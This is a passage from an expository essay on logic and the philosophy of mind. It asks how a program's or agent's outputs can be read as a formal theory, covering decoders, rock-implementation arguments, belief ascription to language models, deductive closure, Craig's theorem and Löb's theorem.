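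A computable decoding rule can still create consistency that the agent's outputs lack. If the decoder skips any sentence whose negation has already appeared, the resulting set never contains both a sentence and its negation. Applied to every arithmetical sentence in the six-line log, this rule keeps "21 is prime" and throws out the correction. To prevent this, the decoder should be local, meaning that what one output asserts doesn't depend on whether it agrees with the others. The decoder can't read each line in isolation, since the word "suppose" may govern several lines. It may keep track of form, such as whether a supposition is open, but it shouldn't compare the content of the sentences.

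The decoder that turns n into the nth theorem of PA is flawed because it proves theorems itself, yet it passes all of these tests. We can fix it in advance, a program can compute it, and it takes one number at a time.

A limit on running time does not rule out such decoders. Suppose the decoder is Feferman's function f for PA, which turns the code of a proof into the proof's last line and any other number into a fixed theorem. It only has to check proofs, which is quick compared with finding them. The counting program eventually prints the code of every proof, so its theory is again PA. We have to forbid the decoder from using the theory's axioms and rules to choose the sentence, whether it searches for proofs or only checks them.

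A useful test of a decoder is to feed it every possible output. With either of the theorem-proving decoders, we still get PA, so the program's selection of outputs makes no difference. With Gödel's coding or the ordinary reading of English, we get every sentence, true and false, so a program whose theory is consistent under such a reading must have been selective about what it printed. The test isn't foolproof. A decoder could treat 0, 2, 4 and so on as positions in a list of theorems and the odd numbers as positions in a list of all sentences. It would pass, yet a program that printed only even numbers would get PA because the decoder had supplied the theorems. Detecting this requires looking at how the decoder works.

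The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) against the "waterfall argument", which holds that the meaning of a computation is always relative to an outside observer. If someone interprets a waterfall as playing chess, Aaronson asks for a reduction, a procedure that converts chess problems into questions about the waterfall. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) reports his conjecture that any chess program that consults a waterfall could do equally well without it, using similar resources. If so, the reduction is solving the chess problems itself. We don't need a conjecture for the counting program, because a theorem prover can do its own counting with very little computation.

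### The dispute about rocks

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a rock implements every computation, and the argument depends on the same kind of unrestricted mapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) starts from the "simple mapping account", on which a physical system performs a computation if we can map its physical states to computational states so that the physical changes match the computational ones. For example, a rock warming in the morning sun goes from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through 0101, just like a NOT gate (a device that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) whose output feeds back into its input.

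Hilary Putnam generalised this in 1988. He argued that an ordinary physical system open to its surroundings is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can therefore match its successive states, like the numbers the counting program prints, to those of any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite set of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam concluded that every such system implements every finite automaton that takes no input. John Searle argued for a similar conclusion, saying that his wall, for example, could count as running the word processor Wordstar.

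Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened to the rock on one occasion. An implementation must also make the right transitions in other circumstances. If the system were in a state that maps to A, however it reached that state, it would have to move to a state that maps to B. The same must hold for every transition in the automaton's table, including those that this run never reached. The warming rock fails this test because it would cool down in the evening instead.

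Chalmers goes on to show that this objection isn't enough by itself. Suppose a system contains a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a different sequence of states, so we can map one sequence to an automaton's actual history and the others to the histories that didn't occur. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. The counting program is more or less a clock, so it's not surprising that asking how it would behave in other circumstances doesn't rule out the bad decoders.

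Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. If a device always outputs zero but also records its inputs and has a dial, then under a suitable mapping it implements an automaton that tests each input for primality before outputting zero. Chalmers addresses this by using automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the state transitions must be correct for every combination of component states. These requirements rule out an arbitrary mapping from whole states to whole states, much as locality does for decoders. Some false implementations remain logically possible, but one with three components would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps.

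In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of a given automaton. A trace consists of the states the automaton passes through on one particular run. It is disputed whether a trace is enough for having a mind, but it is clearly not enough for having a theory, because any finite log could be the beginning of infinitely many different output sets. The theory depends on what the program would print if it kept running.

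People disagree about which computations the rock performs, but nobody disputes that the counting program counts. Chalmers holds that whether a system implements a given complex automaton is an objective question, and that observers only choose which of several correct descriptions to use. Even if he is right, the counting program has the same causal structure whether we decode its numbers as theorems of PA or of another theory. Searle's idea that the description depends on an observer is therefore much more plausible for what the outputs assert than for which program is running.

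### "I", "now" and "no"

A decoder for ordinary language needs more than the printed words. Visser describes a cash machine that wishes him good morning and asks whether he wants to see his balance or withdraw money. It asks whether he wants to do so now, not whether he likes withdrawing money in general. People have arranged for suitable utterances to occur in the right circumstances. The programmers aren't asking him the question, since they don't know him, and neither is the bank manager.

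The machine's question adds nothing to its theory, because a question isn't an assertion. But suppose the screen then shows "You now have 50 euros". To translate this, we have to replace "you" with a particular customer and "now" with a particular time. Otherwise, a different balance shown the next day would contradict this one, even if both were correct.

"I" works the same way. The program with the six-line log might print "I have not checked 21" at step 1 and "I have checked 21" at step 9. These are consistent if we translate them as "By step 1, R has not checked 21" and "By step 9, R has checked 21", where R names the run. A name for the program wouldn't be enough, because two copies might be running and only one may have reached 21. So the decoder has to receive the time and the identity of the run along with each line. This doesn't violate locality, as long as we record both in a fixed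 way and don't choose them afterwards to make the sentences true.

A short answer has to be read together with its question to determine which sentence it asserts, as with the "False" of McDermott's revised program. If a program answers "No" to both "Is 21 prime?" and "Is 21 composite?", its output set is inconsistent with arithmetic, although it printed the same word twice.

We must also decide which questions count. If we include all possible questions, the assertions are still computably enumerable, because another program can run copies of the first in parallel, one for each question, so that a copy that never answers doesn't block the others. But then a single wrong answer to an oddly worded question can make the whole theory inconsistent. If we allow only one standard wording for each question, the output set is smaller and more likely to be consistent, but any conclusion applies only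 to answers to that wording. Some sentences, such as "21 is a fairly small number", have no agreed formal counterpart, so it is usually best to leave them out.

### Ascribing beliefs to language models

Large language models, which generate text by predicting the next word or part of a word, raise most of these problems at once. They answer in ordinary language, their answers vary with the wording of the question, and they play characters on request. Researchers have therefore had to propose criteria for deciding what a model believes.

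Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead of at its text. They discuss probes, which are small separate programs that take the model's internal activity while it processes a sentence and output whether the model represents the sentence as true. A probe is in effect a decoder for internal states. They require four things of a belief-like representation, each of which comes in degrees:

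- accuracy: what the probe decodes is mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer
- coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence
- uniformity: the same decoding method works across different subjects
- use: the model actually relies on the representation in producing its output

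Accuracy alone is too weak a criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is also too weak, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true". To test whether the model uses a representation, researchers can change it from true to false and see whether the model's answers get worse. This would expose the equivalent of a counting program, where the decoder finds impressive beliefs in something the model doesn't use.

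Uniformity and use resemble the constraints on decoders above, but accuracy and coherence need caution because they favor interpretations that make the model's beliefs true and consistent. This is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever explains the model's success. But if we choose an interpretation because it makes the set of outputs consistent, we can't then cite that consistency as a discovery about the model. This matters because the incompleteness theorems assume consistency.

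*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is easy to catch a language model asserting one thing and then something contradictory. If a person did this, we could often look at what they do to decide which statement they believe. A model that only converses has no clear division between actions and utterances, so even its behaviour doesn't make it obvious which statement to treat as its belief.

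In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's answers to differently framed questions. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They gave the model 16 prompts for each case, asking for probabilities, ratings and decisions. They inferred the supposed degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

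They recognised that a flexible enough mapping would let one number encode any behaviour, which was also the problem with the counting program. So they allowed only simple mappings, in which a higher degree of belief always makes a "yes" decision more likely. With this restriction, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Weaker models' "yes" decisions also often required a higher degree of belief when the prompt presented the decision as a bet, even if the stakes were equivalent. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

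This is good evidence that the answers of capable models are coherent in those three areas. It doesn't provide a theory in the logical sense, because a degree of belief about one patient isn't a sentence and the experiment didn't test what follows from what. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Collecting such a model's assertions into one output set therefore requires choosing between the assertions of a single run and those of the model across all its runs, and one set may well be consistent when the other isn't.

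## Closing the outputs under deduction and finding axioms

Once we have fixed which outputs are assertions and which sentences they express, we have an output set. This set need not be a theory, because a theory contains everything its members imply, and a program may not print all the consequences of what it has printed. For example, a program can print "17 is prime" and "21 is not prime" without ever printing their conjunction. Every theory also contains infinitely many logical truths, so a program that stops after finitely many assertions can't have printed a whole theory. A program can print a whole theory if someone writes it to do so, for example by searching through all of PA's proofs forever and printing each theorem it finds.

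To get a theory from other programs, we have to add the consequences ourselves. The result is the deductive closure of the output set.

### What an agent asserts and what it is committed to

In his reply to Lucas, *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, Benacerraf (2003) calls the set of sentences he can prove S, and the set of everything that follows from them by first-order logic S*. He refuses to assume that S and S* are the same, since some deductions would be too long or complicated for him to follow.

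An agent asserts the members of its output set and is committed to the members of the closure. "Committed" here means only that if all the assertions are true, the commitments must be true too. The agent may be unable to derive a commitment, and it may reject the commitment when someone else derives it.

Results about the closure describe the agent's commitments, and only some of these results also hold for its assertions. The closure contains every sentence the agent asserts, but it may also contain sentences the agent never asserts. So when the first incompleteness theorem supplies a sentence that the closure neither proves nor refutes, the agent asserts neither that sentence nor its negation.

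A consistent closure also guarantees that the agent never asserts both a sentence and its negation, but an agent that never does so can still have an inconsistent closure. For example, it might assert "21 is prime", "if 21 is prime, then 3 does not divide 21" and "3 divides 21". None of these is the negation of another, but together they are contradictory. Deduction from true sentences yields only true sentences, so the closure is sound exactly when every assertion is true.

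The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a surprising example of the gap. Suppose someone believes that "1 + 1 = 3" does not follow in PA from their mathematical beliefs, and states this with an arithmetical formula for the closure, of the kind that the next section constructs. This belief implies "if 1 + 1 = 3 follows from my beliefs, then 1 + 1 = 3", because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, the closure then contains "1 + 1 = 3". The textbook describes this as highly counterintuitive. It is less counterintuitive as a claim about what the person is committed to, since they never assert that 1 + 1 = 3 and would deny it if asked.

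### Closing the six-line log

If we count every arithmetical sentence in the six-line log as an assertion, the output set contains both "21 is prime" and "21 is not prime". From these we can derive 2 + 2 = 5:

1. 21 is prime (asserted)
2. 21 is not prime (asserted)
3. 21 is prime or 2 + 2 = 5 (from line 1, because "A or B" follows from A)
4. 2 + 2 = 5 (from lines 2 and 3, because B follows from "A or B" and "not A")

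The same steps work for any sentence in place of "2 + 2 = 5", so the closure is the set of all sentences of arithmetic. Benacerraf reaches the same result slightly differently. For any sentences F and q, "if F and not-F, then q" is a logical truth, so anyone who has both F and not-F can infer q.

If we instead treat "suppose" as opening a supposition, the output set contains only "17 is prime" and "21 is not prime". Both are true, so the closure is sound. The closure also contains 17 ≠ 21, because if the two numbers were equal, either both would be prime or neither would. It therefore contains 0 ≠ 4, because putting seventeen more S's in front of each side of 0 = 4 would give 17 = 21.

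But the closure doesn't contain 2 + 2 = 4. The sign + appears in neither assertion, so both stay true if we read "x + y" as 0 for all x and y. On that reading, "2 + 2 = 4" means 0 = 4, which is false, so 2 + 2 = 4 can't follow from the two assertions.

This closure is incomplete because it lacks some axioms, not because of Gödel's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such theories from "essentially incomplete" ones, which have no complete, consistent extension with decidable axioms. Any consistent theory with decidable axioms that contains Robinson arithmetic is essentially incomplete. A very small arithmetic is enough to show that the log's closure is not essentially incomplete.

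In an arithmetic where counting stops at 21, the successor of 21 is 21, and any sum or product that would exceed 21 is also 21. In this arithmetic, 17 is still prime and 3 × 7 is still 21. There are only 22 numbers, so a program can determine whether a given sentence holds by checking every case. The sentences that hold form a complete, consistent and decidable theory that contains both of the log's assertions.

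For Gödel's theorems to apply, we have to add a base theory that contains enough arithmetic. The table includes the third reading of the log, which counts every line that contains only an arithmetical sentence.

| Assertions read from the log | Closure by logic alone | Closure with PA added |
|---|---|---|
| 17 is prime; 21 is prime; 21 = 3 × 7; 21 is not prime | every sentence | every sentence |
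| 17 is prime; 21 is prime; 21 = 3 × 7 | consistent but unsound | every sentence |
| 17 is prime; 21 is not prime | sound but very weak | exactly PA |

In the last row, the program's outputs add nothing to the theory. PA already proves that 17 is prime and 21 is not, so a program that asserted only "17 is prime", or nothing at all, would get the same theory. The interpreter chose PA, which is reasonable if we want to know what follows from an agent's claims given ordinary arithmetic, but then the result is about the agent's claims plus PA. To say that the agent itself is committed to PA, we'd need evidence from its outputs, such as assertions of PA's axioms, including each induction axiom.

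### Craig's method

If a program can apply our interpretation, the closure of the agent's assertions under deduction is computably enumerable, because another program can alternate between collecting new assertions and deriving consequences from the ones it has. But a formal system needs a decidable set of axioms, and the assertions themselves may not qualify, because we may have no way to decide whether a given sentence is one of them.

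Suppose a program runs side by side all programs that take no input, and outputs the sentence "program q halts", or H(q) for short, whenever program q halts. Suppose its first three outputs are H(4), H(9) and H(2), in that order. If program 7 halts, H(7) will eventually appear, but if it doesn't, we could wait forever without knowing whether H(7) is still to come.

In 1953 the logician William Craig found a way around this. Matos (2014), in *What are the recursion theoretic properties of a set of axioms?*, goes through the method, drawing on Craig's paper and a later account by Putnam:

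1. List the assertions in the order in which the agent makes them, as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.
2. Replace the nth assertion with a conjunction of n copies of itself. So A₁ stays as it is, A₂ becomes A₂ ∧ A₂, and A₃ becomes A₃ ∧ (A₃ ∧ A₃).
3. Use these conjunctions as the axioms.

In the example, the third axiom is H(2) ∧ (H(2) ∧ H(2)), which is logically equivalent to H(2). Every other assertion is also equivalent to its conjunction, so the axioms have the same closure as the original assertions.

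To decide whether a sentence is an axiom, we first compare it with A₁. If they match, it is an axiom. Otherwise, we check whether it consists of n copies of a single sentence, for some n greater than 1. If it doesn't, it is not an axiom. If it does, we run the program until it makes its nth assertion, and the sentence is an axiom only if that assertion is the repeated sentence.

- H(2) ∧ (H(2) ∧ H(2)) has three copies, and the third assertion is H(2), so this is an axiom.
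- H(9) ∧ (H(9) ∧ H(9)) also has three copies, but the third assertion isn't H(9). This is not an axiom, although H(9) ∧ H(9) is.
- H(7) could only be an axiom if it were the first assertion, which is H(4). So it is not an axiom, and we know this without knowing whether program 7 halts. If program 7 does halt, some longer conjunction of copies of H(7) is an axiom.

This check could run forever if the agent stopped making assertions before the nth one. A finite set of assertions is decidable anyway, but we may not know whether the set is finite. We can avoid the problem by using one copy for each step the program took to reach the assertion. To check k copies of a sentence, we then run the program for only k steps.

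So if a program can apply the interpretation, the closure is the set of theorems of a formal system in the strict sense. Feferman's method of turning a machine into a formal system was still missing this step.

But Craig's method doesn't recover the agent's own premises or the steps it took from them. The program found H(2) by running program 2 until it halted, whereas in Craig's system we prove H(2) by deleting two copies from an axiom. Similarly, if a program uses set theory to prove facts about numbers but asserts only those facts, Craig's method gives purely arithmetical axioms, which don't show that the program used set theory.

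*Craig's Theorem*, by Ketland, explains that the method can replace a scientific theory with a set of axioms that mention only observable things and have the same observable consequences. Some philosophers of science considered using it this way. Ketland reports several criticisms, including that the new theory is parasitic on the old one. The philosopher Hartry Field also complained that this "bizarre trickery" does nothing to explain the phenomena in terms of a small number of basic principles.

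Both complaints also apply to agents. We have to run the agent to find out whether a sentence is an axiom. The axioms also depend on the order of the assertions. If the halting program had asserted H(2) before H(9), it would have had different axioms but the same theory. So if the axioms come from Craig's method, it doesn't make sense to ask whether an agent believes "its axioms".

### Agents that make mistakes

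In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. The proof contained an error, which Percy Heawood was the first to expose in print, in 1890. McDermott infers that the mathematical community was in a state of contradiction for those eleven years, and he sees no reason to think any other period is free of contradiction.

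The contradiction came from a step in Kempe's proof. His conclusion that four colours are enough was true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer, so it could not have contradicted any other truth. The faulty step was a method of recolouring maps, which Heawood showed to fail on a particular map. The existence of such a map follows from ordinary mathematics, so anyone who accepted both ordinary mathematics and Kempe's step was committed to a contradiction without having asserted one.

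If we count theorems as assertions but not the steps of their proofs, Kempe's paper adds no false statement to the output set. But McDermott also points out that errors occur in the most carefully refereed journals, and that some have gone unnoticed for more than a century. It would be surprising if every published theorem were true.

If an agent's outputs contain even one contradiction, their classical closure contains every sentence and is nearly useless. A careful mathematician who contradicted herself once by mistake has the same closure as a program that prints sentences at random. The incompleteness theorems don't apply to this closure either. McDermott's program, which contradicts itself on most subjects but not about the shape of the earth, is committed in classical logic to every sentence, including those it doesn't assert.

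*The Mechanist's Challenge*, which defends Lucas's kind of argument, claims that a model of the mind is not even plausible if nobody can vouch for its consistency. It argues that such a model would affirm what it should deny as readily as what it should affirm. This is a fair description of a program that prints its entire closure, if that closure is inconsistent, but not of a program that asserts "17 is prime", never asserts the opposite, and contradicts itself only about 21.

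The paper also argues that if the mechanist admits the system can't prove its own Gödel sentence, the system must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence. This test works for closures but not for output sets. A program that asserts only "21 is prime" and "21 is not prime" is inconsistent even though it leaves out every other sentence.

### Weaker kinds of closure

One way to keep a single mistake from spreading is to consider only some of the agent's assertions. Penrose restricts his argument to those the agent regards as unassailable. McDermott asks what such assertions would correspond to in human practice. Neither publication in a good journal nor a hundred years without correction rules out errors.

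An easier approach is to consider only assertions of one form, such as "program q never halts on input n". The Turing-Kleene theorem then applies without any closure or base theory, whatever else the agent asserts. But the theorem requires all the agent's assertions of that form to be true, which is a strong assumption about a fallible agent, and it does not cover the rest of the agent's mathematics.

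We could also restrict the length of the sentences. There are only finitely many sentences of a given length, and McDermott notes that some machine has a table of the right answers for all of them, even if nobody could build it without already knowing the answers. So there is no fixed length at which every machine must be incomplete. Penrose has an argument, which McDermott reconstructs and accepts, that lets the length depend on the machine. Suppose a machine answers questions about whether programs halt, and any answer it has given and not retracted by a deadline is true. The deadline may depend on the length of the question, as long as a short program can compute it. Then for some length, there is a question that the machine fails to settle by the deadline.

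Another option is to sort the assertions into compartments and close each one separately. With the contradictory reading of the log, we could put the claims about 17 in one compartment and those about 21 in another. The compartment for 21 still contains every sentence, but the one for 17 does not. But we can no longer combine premises from different compartments. If A is in one and "if A, then B" is in another, B need not be in either.

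The first incompleteness theorem still applies to each compartment that is consistent, enumerable and strong enough. It gives a sentence that the compartment doesn't decide, but another compartment may assert that sentence or its negation. As with decoders, we need to fix the compartments before looking for contradictions. Otherwise we could make almost any agent look consistent by putting each assertion in its own compartment.

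The third option is to change to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Some of these logics allow a sentence to be both true and false. If "21 is prime" is both, then the first three lines of the derivation of 2 + 2 = 5 are all true, but line 4 is only false. Such a logic therefore can't include the rule that derives B from "A or B" and "not A". Intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept "A or not A" as a general law, doesn't help, because a contradiction still implies everything in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the incompleteness theorems hold for it too.

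That rule is useful. Without it, someone who knows that 3 or 5 divides a number, and that 5 does not, could no longer conclude by logic alone that 3 does. They would also have to assume that "5 divides it" isn't both true and false.

If we give up the rule, the first incompleteness theorem can also stop applying. Suppose counting stops at 21, and this last number stands for 21, 22, 23 and all later numbers. An equation counts as true if it holds for some of the numbers that its two sides stand for, and as false if it fails for some of them. So "21 = 22" is both true and false, while "2 + 2 = 5" is only false. Every sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers still counts as true, and so do all of PA's theorems if PA is sound. For each sentence, at least one of the sentence and its negation counts as true. A program can decide which sentences count as true, because each variable has only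 22 possible values. Gödel's theorem rules out such a theory only if the theory is consistent, and this one isn't.

### Why no program can check for consistency

Before closing an agent's assertions under classical deduction, we would like to check whether they are consistent. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) shows that no program can correctly decide, for every machine, whether the machine's sentences form a consistent theory when given its code.

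A direct way to see this is to turn a question about halting into one about consistency. Take any program q and any input n, and write a new program N that works like this:

1. N prints the logical truths of the language of arithmetic, one after another.
2. In between, N simulates program q on input n, one step at a time.
3. If the simulation halts, N starts printing all sentences of arithmetic.

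If program q never halts on n, the theory of N contains only logical truths and is consistent. If q does halt on n, the theory contains every sentence and is inconsistent. A program that could decide whether N's theory is consistent for every q and n would therefore detect every case of non-halting without error, which the Turing-Kleene theorem shows is impossible.

Cheng gives a different proof, which uses Gödel's theorem. Suppose a program could pick out all the machines whose sentences are consistent. For each of these machines, Gödel's construction gives a true sentence that the machine doesn't produce. Let M be a machine that lists exactly these sentences. They are all true and therefore consistent, so M is one of the machines picked out. One of the sentences must then be one that M doesn't produce, which contradicts the definition of M.

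A program can detect that a machine's sentences are inconsistent by deriving consequences until it reaches a contradiction. If the sentences are consistent, the search never ends, and failing to find a contradiction so far never proves that there is none. Consistency here is a Π1 claim, and the construction of N shows that deciding such claims is as hard as deciding whether programs run forever.

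Cheng also discusses Rice's theorem, which is much more general. It implies that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide from the code alone whether a given program has it. Soundness is undecidable too, because the theory of program N is sound exactly when program q never halts on n.

We can still prove that some particular programs are consistent. A program that prints only "0 = 0" is obviously consistent, and ordinary set theory proves the consistency of one that lists PA's theorems. But each proof depends on knowing something about the program. For a program that nobody understands that well, consistency remains an assumption, and a long run without a visible contradiction is weak evidence for it.

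## Describing the theory in arithmetic, and which theorems then apply

Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem concern what a theory proves about its own theorems. To apply them to an agent, we need an arithmetical formula that picks out the theorems of the agent's theory. Many formulas pick out the same theorems, and with some of them a consistent theory can apparently prove its own consistency.

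### From a program to a formula

A run of a program is a sequence of states, so we can give it a code number, just like a proof. We can check mechanically whether a number codes a run of a program M by comparing the first state with M's starting state, and each later state with the one M's instructions produce from the state before. Kleene used this to define a decidable relation between a machine, an input and the code of a finished run. As Feferman notes, putting "there is a run such that" in front of this relation gives a Σ1 formula for "the machine halts on this input".

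An agent may run forever, so we also have to include sentences it outputs during unfinished runs. Let Out(x) be the formula "some number codes the beginning of a run in which M outputs the sentence with code x", where a sentence counts as output if the decoder finds it on the designated tape. This formula is Σ1 if the decoder is computable. If M outputs a sentence A, PA proves Out(⌜A⌝), because the code of the beginning of that run is a witness. If M never outputs A, however, PA may be unable to prove ¬Out(⌜A⌝).

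The obvious idea is to use Out(x) as the provability predicate for M's theory. But the standard proofs require three properties of such a predicate, the derivability conditions. According to Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first set of conditions in 1939, and Löb introduced the ones now in general use in 1955. For a theory T and a formula Pr(x), let □A be short for Pr(⌜A⌝). The conditions must hold for all sentences A and B:

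- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D2 means that T can prove its theorems to be closed under modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and "if A, then B" to B. D3 is roughly D1 carried out inside T. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy numbers D2 and D3 the other way round.)

Suppose M prints "0 = 0" and stops. If we add PA as the base theory, M's theory is PA, which proves S0 = S0. But M never prints "S0 = S0", so Out(⌜S0 = S0⌝) is false, and PA doesn't prove it if PA is sound. D1 therefore fails. D3 also fails, because M prints "0 = 0" but never prints the sentence Out(⌜0 = 0⌝). D2 holds, but only because M prints no conditionals and PA can prove this from M's short run.

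PA can also prove that M never prints "0 = S0". This doesn't conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, because the result covers only the sentences M prints, not what follows from them.

### Schwarz's formula for the closure

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, a blog post from 2025, constructs a formula for everything that follows from an agent's beliefs. He starts with a predicate B(x), meaning that the agent believes the sentence with code x. From it he builds BC(x):

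there is a finite list of sentences A₁, …, Aₙ such that the agent believes each of them and PA proves (A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → x.

A finite list is enough because a proof uses only finitely many premises. The list may be empty, so PA's own theorems are always included. Schwarz calls the resulting set of sentences B\*. It is the deductive closure of the agent's beliefs with PA as the base theory.

Schwarz assumes that the beliefs are computably enumerable and consistent with PA, and claims that BC(x) then satisfies all three conditions. But he introduces B as a new predicate, and a new predicate symbol isn't a Σ1 formula, even if some program can list the sentences the predicate applies to. So let B(x) instead be the formula Out(x) for a program that outputs exactly the agent's beliefs.

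**D1.** Schwarz checks that if PA proves A, then PA proves BC(⌜A⌝). This needs no assumption about the beliefs, because PA can exhibit its own proof of A. But Löb's theorem for B\* needs the stronger condition that if B\* contains A, it also contains BC(⌜A⌝). In *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, Kurahashi (2025) states a form of D1 that covers this. It uses one theory whose theorems the formula describes and another, possibly weaker, that proves facts about those theorems. The two versions of D1 differ when A depends on a belief that PA doesn't prove. If an agent believes Con(PA), for example, PA must be able to prove that the agent believes it. We first use enumerability here. "The program outputs Con(PA)" is a true Σ1 sentence, and PA proves all true Σ1 sentences.

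**D2.** Suppose "if A, then B" follows from one list of beliefs and A follows from another. Joining the lists and combining the two PA proofs gives a PA proof of B from the joint list. PA can prove that this always works, whatever the agent believes.

**D3** is the difficult condition. If B(x) is Σ1, so is BC(x), because the rest of BC(x) only requires finding a list and a proof. For every Σ1 sentence σ, PA proves "if σ, then PA proves σ". Applied to BC(⌜A⌝), this means that if BC(⌜A⌝) holds, PA proves it. Everything PA proves follows from the agent's beliefs, so BC(⌜BC(⌜A⌝)⌝) then holds too.

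### Replacing enumerability with introspection

Schwarz suggests that we can do without enumerability if the agent has positive introspection, meaning that whenever it believes A, it also believes B(⌜A⌝). His argument for D3 goes like this:

1. Suppose A follows in PA from the beliefs A₁, …, Aₙ.
2. By positive introspection, the agent also believes B(⌜A₁⌝), …, B(⌜Aₙ⌝).
3. PA can prove that there is a PA proof of A from A₁, …, Aₙ, since this is a Σ1 claim.
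4. From the beliefs in step 2, PA can therefore derive BC(⌜A⌝).
5. So BC(⌜A⌝) itself follows from the agent's beliefs.

The same reasoning gives the stronger form of D1. But D3 requires B\* to *prove* the conditional, so B\* must contain the general principle that whenever the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it. Schwarz adds this principle to PA for his proof, then concludes that he can't consistently believe in the consistency of his beliefs "as long as I'm aware of what I believe". This doesn't follow, because an agent can be aware of each of its beliefs without accepting the general principle.

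To see this, let B be a new symbol with no special axioms, and let C be the sentence ¬BC(⌜0 = S0⌝), meaning that no contradiction follows in PA from the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent believes C, believes that it believes C, believes that it believes that it believes C, and so on, and believes nothing else. If PA is sound, all of these beliefs are true:

1. If B applied to no sentences at all, C would be true, because PA alone proves no contradiction. So C is consistent with PA.
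2. Now let B apply only to C. Then C is true by step 1, and "I believe C" is true as well. So these two beliefs together are consistent with PA.
3. Let B apply to both of them, and repeat. Any finite number of the agent's beliefs is therefore consistent with PA.
4. A contradiction could use only finitely many of the beliefs, so there is none, and C is true of the actual agent.

This agent has positive introspection, and a program can list its beliefs, yet it correctly believes that its beliefs are consistent. It satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. If it also accepted the general principle and remained aware of all its beliefs, D3 would hold and the closure of its beliefs would be inconsistent.

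### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof needs a sentence that is equivalent to a statement about its own code number. The diagonal lemma guarantees that for any formula F(x), there is a sentence D for which Robinson arithmetic proves D ↔ F(⌜D⌝). Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem in Coq*, proves it roughly as follows:

1. Call the result of putting a formula's own code number into it the formula's diagonalisation. A program can compute the code of the diagonalisation from the code of the formula.
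2. There is therefore a formula H(x) that means "the diagonalisation of the formula with code x has a code that satisfies F".
3. Let D be the diagonalisation of H, that is, H(⌜H⌝).
4. D means that the diagonalisation of H has a code that satisfies F. But the diagonalisation of H is D, so D is equivalent to F(⌜D⌝).

For Löb's theorem, suppose that T proves □A → A, and that Pr(x) satisfies the derivability conditions. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula Pr(x) → A gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → A. T proves each of these lines:

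1. □A → A (assumption)
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → A) (diagonal lemma)
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → A)) (D1, applied to one half of line 2)
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → A) (D2 and line 3)
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □A) (D2 and line 4)
6. □ψ → □□ψ (D3)
7. □ψ → □A (lines 5 and 6)
8. □ψ → A (lines 1 and 7)
9. ψ (lines 2 and 8)
10. □ψ (D1, applied to line 9)
11. A (lines 8 and 10)

So T proves A. The proof nowhere assumes that T is consistent.

Schwarz's version of D1 would not be enough for line 10. Line 3 needs D1 only for a sentence that PA proves, but T may prove ψ only because of the assumption in line 1, which need not be a theorem of PA.

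The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = S0. If T proves Con(T), which is the sentence ¬□(0 = S0), it also proves □(0 = S0) → 0 = S0. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = S0 and is inconsistent. So a consistent T doesn't prove Con(T).

So if some program lists an agent's beliefs and B\* is consistent, B\* doesn't contain ¬BC(⌜0 = S0⌝). Since B\* contains all the agent's beliefs, the agent doesn't believe this sentence either.

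A program can violate this. Programs can be written to compute their own code, so let M be a program that prints only the sentence ¬BC(⌜0 = S0⌝), where B(x) stands for "M eventually outputs x". This sentence means that no contradiction follows in PA from what M prints. M's closure proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, so PA refutes the only sentence M prints. The agent with the bare symbol B made what looked like the same claim about itself, but its claim was true.

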